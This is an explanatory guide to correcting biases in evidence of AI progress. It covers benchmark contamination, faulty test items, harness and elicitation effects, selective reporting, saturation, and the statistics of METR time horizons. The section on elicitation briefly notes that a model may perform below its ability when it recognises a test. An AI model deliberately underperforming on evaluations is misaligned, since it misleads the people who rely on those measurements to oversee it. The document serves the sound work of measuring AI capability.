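# How to estimate AI progress from biased evidence

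## What counts as evidence of AI progress and how it misleads

AI progress is the growth over time in what AI systems can do. Companies plan their spending around it, governments time their rules by it, and forecasters try to estimate its extent and pace. Nobody observes it directly, so people infer it from indicators such as test scores, survey answers and counts of code written. Every indicator is inaccurate in some way, often in a predictable direction, so a good estimate of AI progress depends on understanding those errors.

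### The kinds of indicator

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, invented the measure and calculates it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*. On METR's software tasks, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. A composite index merges many benchmarks into one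 number. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can do this because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even in nominally different subjects.

Scores, horizons and indices come from tests, while field measurements come from work that somebody wanted done anyway. For instance, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents (models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) completed its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

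Self-reports are workers' statements about their own speed. In informal Slack polls, for example, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Output counts are tallies of code, papers or products. Expert surveys and forecasts give dates or probabilities for future events.

### What the indicators are evidence of

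The question "how fast is AI progressing?" doesn't specify a target quantity, which is the exact thing a forecaster wants to know. It could mean models' success rate on well-specified tests, their usefulness in real work, the pace of AI research, or the date of some future milestone. A change in one of these may not come with a change in the others.

METR's November 2026 update shows that test results can diverge from performance at real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's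 staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Someone interested in tested coding skill and someone asking whether AI can take over METR's own work would draw opposite conclusions from the update, and both could be right. Success rates also vary between kinds of real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve its models.

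Forecasts of AI milestones can depend more on how the question is worded than on what the respondents know. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, the median was 2116. The 69-year gap is mostly due to the difference between the two questions. Different framings of the same milestone can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years, which is plainly an error. The forecaster Misha Yagudin, cited in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

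The Anthropic polls illustrate the same point within one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on months of access to internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae reports that, by Anthropic's own benchmark index, its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), far below the polls' figure of 12 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make an equally faster company. Even honest and careful answers could leave a large gap, though. Suppose that AI makes half of a research programme's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. A 100-day project then takes 50 days plus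 50/12, or about 54 days, so the programme runs 1.85 times as fast. The one-half is an invented figure, but with any similar share, AI could speed up some of the work twelvefold and the whole programme only about twofold.

Some disagreements about AI progress are only about which scale to use. The ECI rises in roughly a straight line over time, while time horizons curve upwards, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Lewis separates two steps, from the measurement to the thing measured, and from there to what we care about. Even when these links are loose, we can rank models, since the one with the higher score is probably better, but we can't tell how much better it is. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than everything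 that came before it. Lewis concludes that no good scale of general capability exists. We can accept that and still measure how fast something definite is changing. For example, "the horizon doubles every six months" is a claim about task length, and it can be true whether or not capability has doubled.

### Bias and noise

Once a forecaster has fixed a target quantity, a simple model describes what any indicator delivers:

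log₂(reading) = log₂(true value) + bias + noise

Bias is an error that shifts the indicator in one direction and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Noise is random error, which averages out. Most of these errors multiply the indicator (making it "three times too high", for example), so we take its logarithm to make them add. With base 2, one unit is one doubling.

Hours, dollars and speed-ups can go into the formula unchanged. Percentages cannot keep doubling past 100, so it is better to convert them into odds. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46%, for example, is a rise in odds from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.9. The ECI needs no logarithm. Epoch AI notes that it already tracked the logarithm of METR's horizon closely while METR's tasks were hard enough for the best models. For milestone dates, the errors add up in years.

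METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how large the noise can be. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR (2026), this interval reflects chance in which tasks are in the suite. More tasks of the same kind would narrow it.

Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't correct a bias caused by the kind of task. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, where models suffer from poor perception, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. The software figure is therefore 5.3 to 6.6 doublings too high for forecasting clerical work on a screen, and another ten thousand programming tasks would not change that, but it has no such bias for forecasting success on programming tests. Because bias depends on what is being forecast, forecasters have to choose their target before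 they can judge whether the evidence is biased.

Averaging more readings reduces noise but not the bias they share. Averaging n independent readings divides the noise by √n, so the typical total error is √(bias² + noise²/n). Suppose the bias is two doublings upward (a factor of four) and the noise is one doubling. A single reading is typically off by 2.24 doublings, the average of 16 readings by 2.02, and the average of 100 by 2.00. With 100 readings, the 95% interval around the average is only about 15% either way, but the average is still about four times too high. Published intervals usually cover only the noise.

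Psychologists have long distinguished between reliability and validity, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, borrows these terms. A reliable measure gives consistent, replicable results, and a valid one properly measures the ability in question. Validity matters in practice because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, users want to know whether a system can do mathematics but have only its scores on mathematics tests to go by. Test scores can be a poor guide to the ability they are meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that one accuracy test intended to measure social prejudice ranked them more like reasoning tests than like other tests of prejudice. The test may actually measure reasoning, and repeating it would not reveal this.

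### Level bias and trend bias

When estimating the speed of progress, the most important property of a bias is whether it changes over time. A level bias multiplies every reading by the same factor, while a trend bias has a factor that grows or shrinks. The table shows an invented true horizon that starts at 1 hour and doubles every six months, next to two indicators that both start four times too high. The first stays four times too high, while the second's factor doubles every year.

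| | True value | Always 4 times too high | Factor starts at 4 and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| After 12 months | 4 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| After 24 months | 16 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Passes 64 hours | month 36 | month 24 | month 16 |

The indicator with the level bias gives the right doubling time but the wrong dates. Its factor of four equals two doublings, so it passes every threshold 12 months too early. With the trend bias, the growth rate is wrong as well, and the error in dates grows the further ahead one looks, from 20 months for a threshold of 64 hours to 28 months for one of 1,024 hours. A factor that shrinks over time has the opposite effect and makes progress look slower than it is.

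The measured growth rate equals the true growth rate plus the change in bias divided by the time elapsed. The same change in bias therefore distorts the growth rate more over a short span than over a long one. This is why METR's note says it hardly matters whether GPT-2, the earliest model on the chart, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Claude Opus 4.5 is 12.5 doublings from three seconds and 15.1 from half a second, so a sixfold uncertainty at one end changes the average growth rate by only a fifth. METR is less confident about 2025, because most of the longer tasks have estimated human times instead of measured ones. If the estimates are systematically off, the resulting trend bias over this short span could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated that year.

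There is also reason to suspect that test scores increasingly overstate how well AI does real work. METR points out that any task a computer can grade automatically can also be used for training, and companies train their models heavily on such tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, but warns that these metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

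Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claims that the gap is widening. Naam compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on internal work, at 80% success. The benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If those ratios were constant, they would be a level bias of about five doublings, which would make estimated milestone dates badly wrong without affecting the estimated growth rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, which would make it a trend bias. However, the benchmark horizons were converted from the ECI rather than measured directly, so part of the apparent drift could come from the conversion.

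### The order of work

An estimate that takes these errors seriously goes through six steps.

1. Name the target quantity, precisely enough that two people would agree on what would settle it. "The longest research task that OpenAI's agents finish unaided four times in five" will do. "AI research ability" will not.
2. List the indicators that bear on it, including those that point the unwelcome way.
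3. Sign and size each bias. The sign often follows from the mechanism: tidy, automatically graded tasks make models look more useful than they are in untidy work. The size needs a comparison with something closer to the target, such as field data.
4. Correct the reading, or bound it if no good figure for the bias exists. If a horizon reads between two and eight times too high and doubles every six months, its threshold dates are 6 to 18 months too early. If only the sign is clear, the reading still serves as a ceiling or a floor.
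5. Combine the corrected readings, counting agreement for less where indicators share an error.
6. State what would change the result. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers of this sort: longer timelines would need revision if AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Many people skip all this and trust the best-known chart. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's time-horizon graph, and says it is perhaps only a slight exaggeration that the graph is holding up the global stock market. Yet the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which did much to create an impression of acceleration in early 2026, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee thinks nobody could tell from that estimate whether the acceleration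 was real or a statistical artefact.

A biased benchmark can still be useful if the direction of its bias is known, because a forecaster can then bound the error. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and its human testers are a small, biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will replace knowledge workers on a large scale. The objections are sound, but contrived tasks and human testers who are slower than top engineers both push METR's estimate up, so the direction of these errors is known. To the extent that the errors stay constant, they also do not affect the doubling time. Dismissing the benchmark would be justified if its biases were large, changing and in an unknown direction, but Witkin's objections do not establish that. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion of whether benchmarks are doomed took a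 more moderate view, saying that benchmarks may explain less of what we want to know than they used to but still add information.

In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. The 12-hour reading came within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the number literally, given the interval and the scarcity of long tasks, but she concluded that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. How much such a reading should change a forecast depends on how much the reading is corrected. At the older pace of roughly two doublings a year, 12 hours in February grows to about 38 by December, close to the top of her range. If the reading was double the true value, the December figure is about 19, and she did not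 need to raise her January median.

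## Correcting benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are the easiest indicators to correct, because outsiders can often inspect the tasks and rerun the test. Benchmark developers often leave that checking to others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% came with evidence that they measure what they are meant to. Six biases in benchmark scores matter most.

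| Bias | Effect on the score | How to detect it | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items seen in training | Too high | Ask the model to recite solutions; try new items | Rerun on new items |
| Faulty items | Too low if grading is too strict, too high if too lax | Audit the items | Repair and rerun, or bound the score |
| Unsuitable harness or budget | Usually too low | Change the setup and rerun | Use the setup that fits the target |
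| Weak elicitation | Too low | Try more effort and other prompts | Treat the best score as a floor |
| Selective reporting | Too high | Look for missing results | Use independent, uniform runs |
| Saturation | Hides further gains | Compare the gaps between top models with the noise | Treat the score as a floor; find a harder test |

### Test items seen in training

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. The descriptions and the original human fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data.

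OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company noticed that models had memorized some of the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

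Such questioning proves exposure but doesn't measure how many points the model gained from it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is a rough estimate of GPT-5.2's gain on the near-impossible tasks. It may have gained more on ordinary ones, where a remembered fix looks just like one the model worked out itself. A better way to measure the bias is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see how far scores fall. Bean and colleagues report that researchers did this for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and found significant drops. They also point out that scores on a popular test can be misleading even without a leak, because researchers keep the training methods that do well on it.

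Models can also look up answers during the test. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks. According to Hyrax (2026), the coding company Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions came from the project's version history or the public web. When Cursor cut off access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% holds for all its successes, looked-up answers accounted for 55 points of the original score. The model lost only 14 points without access, so it could solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself. The share of copied answers can therefore greatly overstate the bias. Rerunning the test without access gives a better correction, though it can't correct for what the model remembers from training.

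### Faulty items

OpenAI's February audit also looked for faults in the SWE-bench Verified tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the description did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out.

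The 59.4% covers only the audited tasks and comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, which now rates the benchmark "Flawed". The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. An audit of failures mostly finds faults that make scores too low, such as tests that are too strict, because tests that are too lax let wrong solutions pass.

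If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, then a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Because scores were already close to that maximum, this slowdown is poor evidence that models' coding ability was improving more slowly.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, is an example of a full correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen to 42% by the time Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed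 7. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

The rise makes sense because a mathematics test with a wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, which lowers the scores of the best models most. If every correct answer to the 38% of Tier 4 problems with errors were marked wrong, a model that could solve 50% of the problems would score 31%, and one that could solve 98% would score 61%. The better model's true odds of solving a problem are 49 times the other's, but the odds calculated from their scores differ by a factor of only about 3.4. An unchanging set of faulty problems can therefore cause a trend bias, making progress look slower as models get close to solving every problem.

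### Bounding a score when the faults are mixed

Often nobody has repaired the faulty items, and a forecaster has only an estimate of how many there are, as with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI recommended this benchmark in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified and withdrew the recommendation in July, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months.

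The faults this audit counts as "broken" include some that lower scores and some that raise them. Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions make good solutions fail, while tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. So we can't tell from the 30% alone whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

We can still work out how high or low a model's success on the sound tasks could be. The sound tasks make up 70% of the set. Even if the model passed all of them, the remaining 10.3 points of its score would have to come from broken tasks. At the other extreme, it passed every broken task, which accounts for 30 points and leaves 50.3 points from the sound ones. Its success rate on sound tasks would then be 50.3/70, or about 72%. The true rate lies between 72% and 100%. In general, with a pass rate p and a broken share b,

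(p − b)/(1 − b) ≤ success on sound tasks ≤ p/(1 − b),

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 100% counts as 100%.

The calculation assumes that the 30% estimate holds for the whole set, which OpenAI did not fully check. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the set), and software engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The lower bound is 73% using the first figure and 70% using the second, so the disagreement hardly matters. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and any broken tasks among them would lower the bound further. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the entire set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher estimate, because a task with lax tests is broken but still solvable.

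To calculate a single corrected score, we would need to know how the model did on the broken tasks. If we assume that it failed them all, its success rate on the sound tasks would be 80.3/70, or 115%, which is impossible. If we assume that it did equally well on both kinds, the corrected score is still 80.3%, but the audit gives no reason to believe this. A bound is better than a single corrected score whenever some faults raise scores, others lower them, and nobody has separate results for the faulty items. Once somebody has repaired the items and rerun the models, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, the new score is better than any bound.

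Even a wide bound can be enough to show that models improved. Eight months earlier, when the best pass rate was 23.3%, success on the sound tasks was at most 33%. It therefore rose by at least 39 points over that period, and broken tasks cannot explain the whole gain. But broken tasks alone could in principle explain any lead of less than 30 points between two models.

The bound accounts only for faulty tasks, so a forecaster should correct for looked-up answers before using it. For example, applying the bound to Cursor's restricted score of 73.0% for Opus 4.8 Max gives a range of 61% to 100%.

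The best scores on SWE-bench Pro may also reflect some inside knowledge. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents put this at 4.1%. A model that solved every sound task and every task with lax tests, but failed the rest, would score 75.3% by the engineers' count and 76.7% by the agents'. The actual score of 80.3% is higher than both, so the model must have passed some tasks that the reviewers thought had tests or descriptions that should have made it fail. It may have remembered or looked up the fixes, or guessed the missing details. The reviewers may also have been too quick to call tasks broken.

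### Harness, budget and elicitation

A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, and limits on time and spending. Its effect on scores can be larger than the difference between two generations of models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently a model plays compared with humans. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

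ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, or for comparing with earlier scores, because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The 99.9% is better for forecasting what Astra can do in a product that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Neither is a good estimate of success at open-ended work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

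Comparing scores from different harnesses can misstate how much a model improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on a different harness, the Standard one. This made the improvement look like 92 points. On the same harness it was 55, and the other 37 came from changing the harness.

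Subtracting 37 points from other models' scores as a general harness correction would be a mistake. The same kind of change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 25 points. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the group's own harness, against an official 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is even roughly right, the effect varies so much that each model needs its own rerun.

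Changes of harness also distort trends. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified and raised its limits on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and scores improved significantly. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and by default shows only results from the new version. A chart combining old and new results would have shown a jump partly caused by the upgrade. The risk is greater in collections of scores from many sources. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that these generally do not use the same harness for different models.

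Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to perform its best, and weak elicitation makes scores too low. One way to check for this is to see whether attempts end because the model ran out of budget. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI forces a model to answer once it has used 660,000 tokens and ends the attempt at one million, so a failure could mean that the model needed more tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI saw models run out of budget only in odd cases, such as getting stuck in a loop, which suggests that the budget causes little bias there.

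Testers should also vary how much the model reasons before it acts, because more reasoning doesn't always raise the score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning set to "none". Testers should treat the best result as a floor on the model's ability. A model may also perform below its ability when it recognises a test.

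If testers get better at elicitation every year, measured progress includes their own improvement as well as the models'. Rerunning old models with the new methods separates the two.

### Selective reporting

Developers choose which benchmarks, settings and tasks to report, and they have an incentive to choose ones that make their models look better. Omitted tasks are the easiest to correct for, because we can bound their effect. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Developers often have technical reasons for leaving tasks out. Omitting 23 tasks can raise a score by at most 4.6 points. It rises by that much only if the model passes all the remaining tasks and would have failed all 23. Epoch AI makes the same calculation for the 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers. These could change a score by at most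 3.2 points, and probably by much less, because models have solved 11 of them at least once elsewhere.

The choice of setting can matter far more. OpenAI claims on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. That score comes from the more favourable of two harnesses, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's full results give scores for six levels of reasoning effort on each harness. With the Provider Adapter, they range from 96.7% to 99.9%, so picking the best effort level added at most 3.2 points, while picking the harness added 37.

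The choice of benchmark is harder to correct for, because outsiders cannot see the scores that a developer did not publish. Independent testing can help. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes tests of all models in the same setup, which removes the developers' choice of settings but not the faults in the tasks. Forecasters can also write down which benchmarks they will use before they look at the results, and ask why a score is missing. Following developers' choices of benchmark is risky even when the developers are candid. A forecaster who followed OpenAI's advice in February 2026 would have moved from one badly flawed programming test to another.

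Forecasters should also check who paid for a test and who can see it. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This is a reason to give more weight to results on the part that OpenAI cannot see, though it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, a measure of its noise. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high,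 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on one assumption. To stop huge tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. On a hypothetical 500-question test where the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 78%, their method gives an index of 0.94, or very high saturation. Counting all 500 questions gives 0.25, or low saturation. When they reran their analysis using the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for estimating how many are saturated.

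The index also does not require high scores. If the best models are tied at 30%, the test may be too small or too noisy to separate them. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it.

A study of 60 benchmarks found no meaningful difference in saturation between those with public and those with private test questions, but only four had private questions, so this is weak evidence. Private questions may still protect against contamination, which is a separate problem. Larger tests were less saturated. Forty of the benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, so scores may appear to reach a ceiling well below 100%.

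Once a test is truly saturated, correcting its scores can't recover differences in ability that it no longer measures. OpenAI reports 98% for Astra on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which has 41 private problems, so the model presumably solved 40. The 95% interval for its success rate on such problems is about 87% to 99.9%. The corresponding odds of success range from about 7 to 1,600, a span of nearly eight doublings. The result is good evidence that Astra solves at least six in seven such problems, but a far better model could score only one problem higher. To measure further progress, forecasters need a harder test and a way to put its scores on the same scale as the old ones.

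## Reading time horizons near the limit of the test

Tasks can always get longer, so a time horizon has no built-in maximum, unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100. But the tests used to measure it can still saturate. METR can only measure a horizon if it has enough tasks that are too long for the model, and by the spring of 2026 it had almost run out of them.

### From human times to a horizon

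METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks from three collections. Those in SWAA take a person seconds, those in HCAST mostly take minutes to hours, and RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours. METR calculates a model's horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled humans do each task, and METR records how long they take. If nobody has done a task, METR estimates the time.
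2. The model attempts each task, around eight times according to Epoch AI, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rates against the logarithm of task length.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the stricter version.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write out the formula for the curve. In terms of odds, it is

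p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of 4 hours and β = 1. On 1-hour tasks its odds are 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80% of the time. On 4-hour tasks it succeeds half the time, and on 16-hour tasks 20% of the time. Its 80% horizon is therefore 1 hour.

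Real curves can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. On such a flat curve, a small difference in success rate makes a large difference to the horizon. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded at 60% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would have been more than nine and a half hours with the same slope.

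The horizon also depends on what counts as human working time. METR's 2025 post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* discusses, in a footnote, another set of tasks whose time estimates leave out the time a person needs to get to know the code. This matters most for short tasks. Suppose getting to know the code takes half an hour. Tasks with 5 minutes and 4 hours of actual work then take 35 minutes and 4.5 hours in total. If models need a year to get from the first task to the second, the horizon doubles every 2.1 months with the half hour left out and every 4.1 months with it included.

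METR also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted flexible curves to results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

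This casts some doubt on the fast growth measured in 2024. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had one of 40 minutes, so most of that rise fell in the easy range. But growth stayed fast afterwards, which the easy range can't explain. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months. Even at the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5 hours, it doubled every 4.8 months.

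### When a model solves nearly every task

To locate the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of results.

Time horizon estimates near the limit of the test can be badly wrong. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of 1-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are five that take 16 hours. The table shows the horizon we get by drawing a logistic curve through the success rates at 1 hour and 16 hours.

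| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 30 hours |
| 4 of 5 | about 1,800 hours |
| 5 of 5 | none, because the curve never falls to 50% |

One more success raises the horizon from 30 hours to most of a working year. METR's estimates are steadier because they use many tasks of intermediate length, but they have the same weakness. The METR researcher David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

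METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. The number of tasks of at least 8 hours had risen from 14 to 31 in January, but few tasks were still hard enough to establish an upper limit. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

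Many of the human times for the longest tasks are also estimates, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval. If METR overestimated the human time for all of these tasks by a factor of two, a horizon that depends on them would be about twice as long as it should be.

### Using a lower bound in a trend

Entering a model's time horizon of "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours when fitting a trend makes progress look too slow if the true value is higher. Leaving the model out has a similar effect, because the models that exceed the scale are the strongest.

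The better way is to score each possible trend by the probability it gives to a horizon above the bound. Statisticians call this censored regression. If a trend predicts a horizon of m and actual horizons scatter around the trend by s doublings, the probability of exceeding a bound L is

Φ(log₂(m/L)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ordinary readings, the forecaster uses the normal density as usual, then chooses the trend that makes all the data together most probable. The next table compares the two treatments for a bound of 16 hours and a scatter of one doubling. In the middle column, 1 would be a perfect match. Only comparisons within a column matter.

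| Horizon the trend predicts | Score if the reading is exactly 16 hours | Score if it is at least 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 20 hours | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 40 hours | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 80 hours | 0.07 | 0.99 |

If we treat 16 hours as exact, a trend that predicts 80 hours looks very unlikely. If we treat it as a lower bound, it still counts against slow trends but hardly helps us distinguish between fast ones, so we need the rest of the data for that.

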